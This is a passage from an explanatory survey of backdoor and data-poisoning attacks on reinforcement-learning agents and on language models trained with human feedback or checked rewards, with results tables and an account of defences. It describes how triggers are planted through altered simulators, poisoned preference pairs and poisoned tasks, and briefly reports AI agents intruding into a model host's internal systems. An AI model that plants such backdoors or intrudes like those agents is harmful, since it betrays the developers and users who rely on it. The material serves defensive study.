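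Suppose the target action is moving in the two-state world, where staying earns 1, moving earns 0 and γ is 0.9. A learner that otherwise always stays has a value of 10. If it moves when it sees the trigger, it carries on as usual and its value remains 10. If it stays, the simulator carries out a random action, which earns 0.5 on average. One random action reduces the value to 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and four in a row reduce it to about 8.3. The learner therefore does better by moving, although every reward it receives is genuine.

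A limit on rewards stopped SleeperNets in several environments, but it does not stop Daze, because taking the target action harms the learner only after deployment, not during training.

### What the theorems assume

The attack works only if random actions are costly. Rathbun and colleagues therefore assume that acting at random is never optimal. In every state, the best policy must satisfy

V(s) > average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

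In the two-state world, V is 10 and the average of the two Q values is 9.5, so the condition holds. It fails in any state where all actions are equally good, such as a fork between two paths of the same length. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should usually work even then, because a dazed learner is likely to reach other states where random actions do reduce its reward.

From this assumption they proved two theorems:

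- Every policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action in all triggered states.
- Every policy that is optimal in the altered simulator is also optimal in the ordinary states of the original environment.

The proof compares the maximum value a learner can achieve in the original and altered simulators. The learner could have chosen the random actions itself, so the altered simulator offers no higher value than the original. A learner that always takes the target action under the trigger still achieves the original's maximum value. One that ignores the trigger must take a random action, which by assumption leaves it worse off. The second theorem follows because a learner that obeys the trigger is never dazed, and the ordinary states work for it as they did before.

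The theorems also require that the learner can distinguish triggered, dazed and ordinary states. Rathbun and colleagues guaranteed this in their tests on standard control tasks by adding an artificial marker to the observations. Those tests therefore measure how well an agent learns the target action from the altered dynamics, but give little evidence about whether a realistic trigger would be as easy to learn.

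### Results in simulation

The table gives results averaged over five PPO training runs at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard simulated robot tasks. Rathbun and colleagues designed the other two tasks, in which the learner receives images from a depth camera.

| Task | Success, Daze | Success, TrojDRL | Success, SleeperNets | Return, Daze | Return, SleeperNets | Return, no attack |
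|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,511 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 1,932 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0% | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 159 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 404 | 441 |

On Intersection, SleeperNets had a higher success rate than Daze, but its benign return was a third below normal. An owner who knew the normal return would probably reject the agent before anyone could use the trigger. The return also had a standard deviation of 138, compared with 2 for unattacked agents, so some runs probably had very low returns while others were close to normal.

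Daze reduced the average return by 5 per cent on Intersection and 11 per cent on Waiter. The drop on Intersection was only 12 points, but that is several times the normal variation between unattacked agents. A user would have to know what an agent scores after training in a clean simulator to notice the drop, and someone who has only the altered simulator lacks that baseline.

The low success rates of the older attacks on the first three tasks are weak evidence against reward poisoning in general. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were originally designed for learners that choose from a list of actions, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous movements. They suggest that a better adaptation might succeed more often. They left out Q-Incept because it has to pick the best action from a list.

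On four Atari games, where the older attacks needed no such adaptation, the differences were small. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, Daze succeeded 97.6 to 99.9 per cent of the time, Q-Incept 99.2 to 100 per cent and TrojDRL 88.2 to 98.6 per cent, while SleeperNets succeeded every time. The figures don't support Rathbun and colleagues' claim that Daze also greatly outperforms the earlier attacks on average benign return. In Breakout, the return was lower with Daze than with TrojDRL or SleeperNets, and in Frogger it was only 3 points higher than with SleeperNets, with a standard deviation of 88. More importantly, an attacker without access to rewards did about as well as attackers who could change them freely.

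Daze also worked on other learning algorithms. With TD3, which learns from stored experience, it succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time on the three standard control tasks. Results with DQN were less consistent. At a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent, the attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time on Q\*bert but 74.1 per cent on Breakout, where it needed a poisoning rate of 1 per cent to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Poor moves often do little harm in Breakout, so being dazed may hurt the learner less there. This explanation would fit the theory, but the experiments didn't test it.

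### The robot demonstrations

Rathbun and colleagues then transferred the Intersection and Waiter agents to real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot must wait for another robot to cross before setting off, but with the trigger in view it drove forward and hit the other robot. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, but with the trigger in view it turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Both robots completed their tasks when the trigger was absent.

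The demonstrations show that an agent can learn a backdoor entirely in simulation and still have it when it uses real sensors and motors, but not how often this works. The success rates of 92 and 93 per cent were measured in the simulator, while the evidence from the real robots is videos and records of their speed. Rathbun and colleagues also made the simulated and real rooms nearly identical and surrounded them with flat walls, so that background objects wouldn't interfere. A company that supplies one simulator to many customers would not have this control over where the customers use their robots.

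These robots had only a depth camera, but many robots combine several sensors. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, first posted in January 2026, tested an attack on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a colour camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The attacker can put a trigger in front of the camera but can't control the LiDAR readings, which change with the robot's position, so the same trigger appears in many different observations. To make the backdoor more reliable, the attack trains the agent on a range of triggers instead of just one.

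On the real robot, the agent carried out the target behaviour in 83.5 per cent of trials with the trigger, compared with 57.0 per cent for BadRL, 34.5 per cent for TrojDRL and 21.3 per cent for SleeperNets. Without the trigger, the attacked robot reached its goal in 89.1 per cent of trials, against 91.1 per cent for a clean one. With a single fixed trigger, the new attack's success rate fell to 43.4 per cent. Raising the poisoning rate from 5 to 15 per cent increased the success rate to only 89.4 per cent, and the robot then reached its goal in 81.6 per cent of trials without the trigger.

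The study gives stronger evidence than the Daze demonstrations about reliability on hardware, because the researchers measured success on the robot itself. Their explanation for why fixed triggers failed is less convincing. They blame the uncontrolled LiDAR readings, but they never tested a robot without LiDAR. Changes in lighting and camera angle could also be responsible, since success fell to 56.7 per cent when training omitted simulated variations of that kind.

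The attack also requires control over training, although the study describes an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training data. The method takes a trained agent and trains it further with an extra objective that directly favours the target behaviour. The supplier of a finished agent or of the training software could do that, but the supplier of a simulator couldn't.

A third hardware study, *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (September 2026), attacked policies that turn camera images into movements of a robot arm. In the best case, the arm carried out the malicious movement in all 10 trials, but an attack that works three-quarters of the time would produce the same result in about one of every 18 sets of 10 trials.

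### Compromised libraries and edited agents

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, which first appeared in 2025, examines attacks by two other suppliers, those who provide training libraries and those who provide finished agents. In the first attack, TrojanentRL, the attacker tampers with a library's buffer, which holds recent experience until the learner uses it. When a user installs the library and trains an agent normally, the buffer alters the experience before the learner receives it. In the second, InfrectroRL, the attacker takes somebody else's finished agent, changes a small number of its weights without any training so that it responds to a trigger, and uploads the result under a similar name.

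The table gives the success rate of each attack and the share of its return that the agent lost when the trigger was present.

| Game | Library: success | Library: return lost | Edited agent: success | Edited agent: return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97.2% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Breakout | 29.9% | 40.8% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Q\*bert | 31.3% | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 23.5% | 77.9% | 100% | 73.4% |
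| Seaquest | 96.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 92.2% | 100% | 75.6% |

The compromised library produced a dependable backdoor in only three of the six games. In Breakout, the agent took the target action 29.9 per cent of the time (see table), not much more than the 25 per cent expected if it chose at random among the game's four actions. In Space Invaders, the trigger ruined the agent's play but usually didn't make it do what the attacker wanted, which is closer to a destructive attack than a constructive one. TrojDRL had nearly the same pattern of results in the same tests, which makes sense because the two attacks alter the learner's experience in similar ways.

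The edited agents responded to the trigger almost every time, but without it they sometimes played worse than a clean agent, earning 85 per cent of its return on Q\*bert and 87 per cent on Seaquest. The study proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss is small when the connections the attacker sacrifices contributed little to the agent's decisions, a condition that may not hold in every network.

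The study emphasises that both attackers need less access than earlier ones. This is true of entry, since neither has to break into the user's machine. But once the user installs the compromised buffer, it can read and change stored experience much as an intruder could.

Retraining an agent from scratch removes a backdoor edited into its weights, but it doesn't help against a compromised library, because the new agent learns from altered experience too. According to the study, TrojanentRL therefore withstands every defence based on retraining, but this assumes that the defender retrains with the same library. If the defender replaced the library first, the new agent would learn from clean experience.

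Continuing to train a backdoored agent removes the backdoor less reliably than starting again. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers planted a backdoor in a language-model agent by poisoning 5 per cent of its training examples, then gave it further reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks. The agent became better at its tasks but kept the backdoor, because it could take the malicious action and still complete the task without losing any reward.

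### Incidents outside research

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone planting a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning agent during training, except in research. But attackers have repeatedly compromised the channels through which such a backdoor could spread.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* lists three precedents. In one, a malicious package replaced a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In another, somebody hid a backdoor in a compression library that many Linux systems use, which could have let an attacker run commands on them remotely. The third, AIJacking, was a weakness in how Hugging Face, the largest host of public models, handled renamed accounts. An attacker could have taken over an old name and supplied files to users who still relied on it.

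Hugging Face also suffered an intrusion in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruders, a large group of AI agents, then obtained credentials and reached several internal systems. The company found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and its checks found its published software clean. The incident shows that intruders can reach internal systems at a major model host, but it does not show that anyone has used such access to plant a backdoor.

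*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, about one in 650,000, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main group of files contained a hidden program for controlling a Windows computer remotely. This is conventional malware distributed with a language model. "Victims" may be too strong a word, because a download doesn't prove that the program ran.

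The scan also doesn't measure how common trained-in backdoors are. Malware has to be in the file as a program or a command, while a trained-in backdoor consists of ordinary-looking weights. The lack of known cases could mean that attackers prefer easier methods, such as stealing passwords, or that nobody has found the backdoors. The first explanation seems more likely to be the main reason, since an attacker needs both a valuable target and a way to present the trigger later, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

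### Practical precautions

Code review is the most direct protection against Daze, because the simulator's code has to present the trigger and replace the learner's actions. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend open-source or in-house simulators, although they accept that a reviewer can miss things. Developers often add random disturbances to a simulator so that agents learn to cope with real conditions, so code that makes random changes isn't suspicious in itself. Being open source also didn't prevent the backdoor in the compression library. Review can't protect against an edited agent, because nobody can tell what an agent's weights are meant to do by reading them.

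Provenance, a record of where each component came from, helps more in that case. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends established software practices that apply equally to reinforcement learning. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and a digital signature ties the file to its publisher. Users who check both against a trusted source can spot an altered copy of a well-known agent. A reproducible build lets anyone confirm that a finished program matches the source code that reviewers read. A bill of materials lists every component, so if one turns out to be malicious, the owner can find the agents that need retraining. These practices don't protect a user whose original supplier is dishonest, because a malicious simulator can carry a valid signature.

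Isolation limits what a bad component can reach. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a popular library that let a malicious model repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Such a flaw would do much less harm to a user who opens unfamiliar models in a sandbox, a restricted environment without access to credentials or other projects. In reinforcement learning, developers can also run the simulator on a separate machine that receives only actions and returns only observations. The simulator's supplier then can't reach the rewards or the stored experience, which rules out attacks such as SleeperNets and Q-Incept, but not Daze, which needs only the actions and observations.

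A second simulator from an unrelated supplier would help with this remaining risk. Developers could give both simulators the same actions and look for differences that ordinary randomness doesn't explain, although a rare trigger might take many comparisons to find. They would also have a clean environment for testing the finished agent, which defences often assume the defender already has. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks an agent's behaviour step by step after deployment, is one example.

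## Poisoned feedback when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning get much of the feedback they use from paid annotators, public datasets and users. Someone who contributes to that feedback can try to impose a target policy or plant a backdoor without changing the developer's code.

### How feedback trains a language model

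A language model first learns to predict text, then usually learns to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators then compare two responses to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores fit the annotators' choices:

P(annotator prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

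Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer response A to response B. The best fit gives A a score 0.85 higher than B's. If an attacker adds six votes for B, the count becomes 9 to 7 in B's favour, and B's score is then 0.25 higher than A's.

The language model then writes its own responses, and an algorithm such as PPO makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting policy μ, so training maximises

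average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ μ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same goal without a reward model or any trial and error. It uses the recorded pairs to raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one.

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer instead of a human judging it. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the model attempts each task several times. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

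The terms from control tasks translate as follows:

| Control task | Language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and any text written so far |
| Action | The next piece of text, or the whole response |
| Reward | The score from the reward model or the checker |
| Target policy | The attacker's preferred probabilities for the responses to each prompt |

Within a single response, each new state is the previous text plus the newly generated token, so an attacker cannot poison the dynamics. Theorists often treat the whole response as one action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit: each prompt is a state, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next.

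### Who can influence the feedback

In the earliest of these experiments, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes some of the prompts and ranks the responses to them. The attacker could also be a dataset supplier. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonBench* that developers usually don't know the full history of their preference data, some of which comes from other language models.

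Ordinary users may be able to poison a model if a company trains it on their votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user with no special access, only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could change a model's behaviour for everyone. The changes included false facts, fake financial news and less secure code.

Answer checkers replace human annotators, but outsiders can still supply the tasks. Some projects also share the work of writing responses among many computers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) found that malicious participants in such a project could succeed in their attacks up to 100 per cent of the time within 50 rounds of GRPO training on mathematics and coding.

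### How many preferences a target policy requires

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many preference pairs an attacker must add to a dataset to make the learner adopt a policy within a set tolerance of the target. They assume that the attacker knows the environment, the starting policy and the learning method, and can always find two responses whose features, as represented by the learner, differ in exactly the way the attack requires.

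For a learner that trains a reward model and has no penalty for leaving its starting policy, Nika and colleagues reuse a result from known environments: the target policy only has to beat policies that differ from it in one state. But the attacker can't set the rewards directly and has to add enough pairs to pull the learned rewards into the right range. The number of pairs that is enough grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset, much like the upper limit on total reward changes that Ma and colleagues proved in 2019.

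For DPO, they also proved a lower limit. It applies to log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of features determines each response's probability:

pairs needed ≥ 2 · ⌈(λ / 2ξ) · (d − √ε)²⌉ − n

Here d is the distance between the weights of the target and starting policies, ε is the tolerance, n is the number of existing pairs, λ is the strength of a second penalty on changes to the weights, and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. The brackets mean rounding up. With λ at 1, a distance of 10, a negligible tolerance and no existing pairs, the attacker needs at least 360 pairs. Halving the distance reduces the minimum to 90.

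The last term makes the limit much less useful in practice. In this example, the limit falls to zero once the dataset already holds 360 pairs, and the preference data that Rando and Tramèr poisoned contained about 42,500. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* states that Nika and colleagues showed an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset, but they proved only that such a number is enough.

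Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target policy moves further from the starting policy. This seems too strong, because their comparison holds the learned reward fixed, while a more distant target generally requires a larger reward. If both methods use the same features and start with no data, the reward weights that produce the target are β times the difference between the target policy's weights and the starting policy's. The number of preference pairs the attacker needs then grows with the square of the distance under both methods, and the ratio between the two numbers depends on β.

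An attacker who can only reverse existing labels has fewer options. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that, for log-linear DPO, each reversal shifts the training gradient (the direction and strength with which the data push the weights) by a fixed vector no longer than 2β. If the clean data push away from the target with strength G, the attacker must therefore reverse at least G/(2β) labels, or 100 labels when G is 20 and β is 0.1. Even unlimited reversals may fail, because no combination of the available shifts may produce the required one. Deciding whether any combination works is NP-hard in general.

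### Corrupting the reward model is the easier half

Most experiments test backdoors, although the theory is about a target policy for every prompt. Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who adds a trigger to some prompts and prefers the more harmful response to each. They poisoned a public dataset and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward model scored the safer of two responses higher when the trigger was present.

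| Share of data poisoned | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 0.5 per cent, or 212 conversations, was enough to make the reward model favour the harmful response more often than not. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed between 73 and 77 per cent at every poisoning rate, so a standard test would not have revealed the poisoning.

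The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. After PPO training, the backdoor appeared only when about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, ten times the share that reversed the reward model's preference. Poisoning 3 per cent was enough if PPO training ran for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Rando and Tramèr attribute the gap to the attacker's lack of control over what the language model writes during reinforcement learning, since the reward model can't reinforce a harmful response that the language model never produces.

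When the attack succeeded, it worked on kinds of harmful requests that the poisoned data didn't include. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data didn't generalise this way.

Attacking through the reward model alone is probably harder than the 5 per cent figure suggests, because in the main experiments the poisoned data also entered supervised fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr state that the attack works without this step, but later results suggest that the step matters. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the model had also seen poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning before the unwanted behaviour grew more common during reinforcement learning.

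In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of poisoning supervised fine-tuning data and reward-model data, separately and together, on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced an attack success rate above 90 per cent, but clean PPO or DPO training then reduced it to nearly zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5 per cent. When both stages were poisoned, the success rate rose sharply in the larger models but not in the smallest.

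A standard formula helps explain why the stages interact. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

μ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a model chooses between a refusal and a harmful response, the corrupted reward model scores the harmful one higher by 1, and β is 0.2. The odds of the harmful response then rise by a factor of about 148. A starting probability of 0.1 per cent rises to 13 per cent, and a starting probability of 10 per cent rises to 94 per cent. The gap between these two outcomes may be wider in practice, because PPO has little to reinforce when the model almost never produces the harmful response.

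A near-zero attack success rate after clean training is weak evidence that a backdoor has gone, because later reward-model poisoning can revive it. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", since a developer who tests each stage separately might consider both attacks negligible. A clean DPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and PPO did prevent the poisoning from reviving the backdoor.

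### Direct preference optimisation in experiments

The experiments don't support the idea that DPO is the safer method. Sanderson and colleagues tested DPO with clean supervised fine-tuning on the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had resisted the PPO attack. Poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent, and poisoning 2 per cent gave 100 per cent. *SAFER* (2025), a study of how reward models represent safety, cites earlier work in which poisoning 0.5 per cent was enough to plant a harmful backdoor through DPO. DPO trains directly on the poisoned responses, so the attack doesn't depend on the model producing them itself. Nika and colleagues' theory leaves out this difference because it assumes that both methods find the best solution for their data.

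Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly with DPO. In one attack, poisoned pairs made up 3 per cent of the data and taught the model to mention a brand or political topic in response to a trigger. Averaged over four targets, the rate of such mentions rose by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, but in the Yi-1.5 family the larger model was slightly more resistant.

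Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the share of poisoned data. For one brand and an 8-billion-parameter model, their fitted mention rate is 0.06 per cent with no poison, 0.25 per cent at a share of 1 per cent, 4.5 per cent at 3 per cent and 79 per cent at 5 per cent. Small shares had little effect in this case, and the danger lies in how quickly the effect grows at larger ones. These figures suggest that the paper overstates its conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can greatly change a model's behaviour.

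The benchmark also showed that a backdoor can respond to triggers that resemble the original but never appeared in the poisoned data. Blocking one known trigger may therefore leave others working.

A model can also learn the attacker's preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the DPO pairs, and two models came to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all of those pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30 per cent of the time with a Pythia model and 7 per cent with a Qwen model. One possible reason is that DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other response, but not necessarily likely overall. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model will still seldom write it.

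### Tasks with automatically checked answers

Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning because its training uses no preference labels from outsiders. That rules out poisoned labels, but an attacker may still be able to alter the tasks. A checker that examines only the final answer can also give full reward to a response that contains harmful material elsewhere.

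In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) exploited this gap without changing the checker. They added 200 poisoned tasks to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000, a share of 1.5 to 2.4 per cent. The table gives the results for models trained on mathematics. The middle columns show how often each model gave a harmful response when the trigger was present.

| Model | Harmful, clean training | Harmful, poisoned training | Task score, clean | Task score, poisoned |
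|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.5% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

The attack barely changed task scores, or safety when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 54 percentage points across all five models and three kinds of task. The abstract gives an average of 73 per cent, which is more than the largest increase in the results, 65 points.

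Even without poisoned training, the trigger raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on one standard set of harmful requests from 2 to 18 per cent. Poisoned training raised it further, to 59 per cent, so most of the effect came from training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers are long instructions, which a filter could spot more easily than a single word.

They also attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, with success rates of 84.2 per cent after training on mathematics and 79.6 per cent after training on code. The rate was 83 per cent for short chains of reasoning and 87 per cent for long ones. The difference is too small to establish their suggestion that longer reasoning makes the attack more effective, but there is no sign that reasoning protects the model.

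Accidental errors in training data are a separate problem from deliberate poisoning. Several researchers had concluded that RLVR tolerates noisy data well, but *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this after tests on a dataset with genuine noise. Such noise lowers performance without teaching a chosen behaviour, so the study supports concern about destructive attacks more than constructive ones.

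### What carries over from control tasks

Exploration limits attacks on both language models and game-playing agents, since TrojDRL's weaker attacker also had to wait for the learner to try the target action. The backdoored language models kept their ordinary scores, much as the backdoored game-playing agents did.

SleeperNets needed large reward changes to cancel what the learner could earn later in an episode. When a language model is trained on single responses, the episode ends with the response, so the attacker only has to make one response score higher than another. Limiting the size of rewards, which stopped SleeperNets in several games, would therefore do little here, and preference labels contain no numerical reward to limit. Future rewards would matter again for an agent that takes many steps to complete a task, but none of these preference experiments tests such an agent.

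Poisoning rates from attacks on game-playing agents don't carry over to language models either. TrojDRL could succeed by altering 0.025 per cent of training steps, far below the 1.5 to 5 per cent typical of successful language-model attacks. But that share amounted to 20,000 game states, while Guo and colleagues used 200 tasks, each of which the model attempted many times.

Researchers disagree about whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Guo and colleagues found that 200 poisoned tasks worked about equally well in larger and smaller training sets. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share matters more, because two passes over data that was 3 per cent poisoned produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 per cent. This is a less direct test, since the second pass only repeats the same examples. If the number matters more, a large dataset offers less protection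 than its size suggests.

### Defences in the same studies

Changing the preference-learning algorithm helped only a little. Fu and colleagues compared five algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter model, using an attack that made responses less helpful or more harmful when the trigger was present. The average loss on their scale was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, but IPO models departed further from normal behaviour without the trigger. rDPO, a version of DPO built to tolerate wrong labels, reduced the loss only to 28.6. Such methods usually assume that errors are random, but an attacker's errors all favour the same behaviour. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, two techniques for stabilising training did no better than plain GRPO.

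Guo and colleagues tested four defences on finished models. RPO and Self-Reminder guard against harmful requests in general, while CleanGen and CROW are designed for backdoors. The table shows the attack success rates on a 3-billion-parameter model with 200 poisoned examples.

| Defence | Backdoor from supervised fine-tuning | Backdoor from RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| RPO | 77.5% | 61.5% |
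| Self-Reminder | 68.0% | 56.5% |
| CleanGen | 28.5% | 57.0% |
| CROW | 23.5% | 61.0% |

The specialised defences removed most of the supervised backdoor but little of the one from reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes how the model decides, while supervised fine-tuning creates a shallower association between the trigger and particular responses. The RLVR backdoor also worked more often on types of harmful task outside its training, with a success rate of 81.9 per cent, against 38.9 per cent for the supervised one. These comparisons involve one small model and one kind of trigger, and they don't include a checker that examines the whole response for harmful content, which would address the cause more directly.

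Other defences work on the feedback before or during training. *SAFER* breaks a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and uses them to find suspect preference pairs and clean the data. The same features could help an attacker choose which pairs to alter. For shared GRPO training, *Hail to the Thief* proposes two defences, which stopped all but one of the attack types tested.

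Developers can't filter harmful prompts out of safety training, because the model needs them to learn what to refuse. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. An attacker who writes a triggered prompt would then usually need an accomplice to reward the harmful response. This wouldn't stop someone who supplies the whole dataset.

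## Learning methods that withstand corrupted experience

Screening annotators and filtering datasets can keep some poisoned experience out of training. Researchers have also designed learners that tolerate some poisoned experience. Every such design assumes a limit on the attacker, because a learner whose records might all be false could infer nothing about the real environment. Some assume that the attacker tampers as little as possible, some that the total tampering is limited, and some that the attacker alters only a few recorded episodes.

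### Working backwards from a least-cost attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an offline learner that receives altered rewards. They assumed that the attacker makes the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin ε. Such an attacker lowers another policy's score only until it trails the target by ε, so if a policy trails by exactly ε, the attacker may have lowered its score. The learner can also identify the target, because it is the best policy under the altered rewards.

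Take a single state with two actions, where A truly earns 1 and B earns 0. The attacker wants the learner to choose B, with an ε of 0.1. The smallest change (at p = 2) lowers A's reward to 0.45 and raises B's to 0.55. A learner that sees these numbers and knows ε can infer that the true rewards are

A = 0.45 + x and B = 0.55 − x, for some x ≥ 0

The learner can't determine x, which has no upper limit. If it chooses B more often than A, its true score could be arbitrarily low. If it chooses A more often, it would score less than 0.5 if x were 0. If it chooses each action half the time, x cancels out and it scores 0.5 whatever the true rewards are, so an even mixture has the best worst case. The learner would have scored 0 if it had trusted the altered rewards, and 1 if it had known the true ones.

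In larger environments, the possible true rewards are

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ_neighbour − ψ_target)

Here ψ gives the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The sum covers each state and action whose neighbour policy, which differs from the target only there, trails by exactly ε. The α values are unknown but never negative. Among the policies whose true score can't fall as any α grows, the learner chooses the one with the highest score under the altered rewards. This is a linear program, and its solution comes with a guarantee:

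true score ≥ score under the altered rewards

The learner can calculate the right-hand side, so it knows the lowest score it could get. In the four-state chain that Rakhsha and colleagues used, the best policy scores 0.34 under the true rewards and the target policy scores −0.42. The defended learner scored 0.03, about 60 per cent of the way from the target policy's score to the best policy's.

For this guarantee to hold, the learner must know the transition probabilities and an upper limit on ε, though not its exact value. The attacker must also have minimised the change under the norm that the learner assumes. If the limit on ε is too low, the learner treats the rewards as genuine and adopts the target policy. A limit that is too high can reduce performance when nobody has tampered with the rewards. For example, if action A earns 0 and action B earns 1, a learner that allows for an ε of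 1 or more mixes the two actions and scores 0.5, when trusting the rewards would have earned 1.

Random noise weakens the defence because competing policies no longer score exactly ε below the attacker's chosen policy. In two small environments, the defended learner still did better than an undefended one, but noise added after the attack hurt it more than noise already present when the attacker chose the changes. Accepting gaps close to ε improved the defence under noise but could lower the learner's score when there was no noise.

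The guarantee applies to the learner's score and doesn't prevent the learner from following the target policy. In the one-state example, the learner still takes the target action half the time. Banihashem and colleagues also proved that, in some cases, the defended policy does worse than the target policy under some possible true rewards.

### How the loss grows with the corruption

Other researchers assume nothing about the attacker's goal and limit only C, the total amount of corruption. They measure the learner's regret against the best policy in the uncorrupted environment. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, studied corrupted dynamics, assuming the learner already knows the rewards. They measure each corruption by the largest relative change in any next state's probability. Raising one probability from 0.1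 to 0.2 and lowering another from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore counts as 1. Rakhsha and colleagues' measure gives 0.2 for the same change, so a value of C is hard to interpret without knowing how it is defined.

Ye and colleagues proved that regret over T episodes grows no faster than √T + C, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on episode length and the complexity of the environment. The table sets those factors to 1 and T to one million, with each episode's total reward between 0 and 1.

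| Corruption C | Limit on total regret | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 101,000 | 0.101 |

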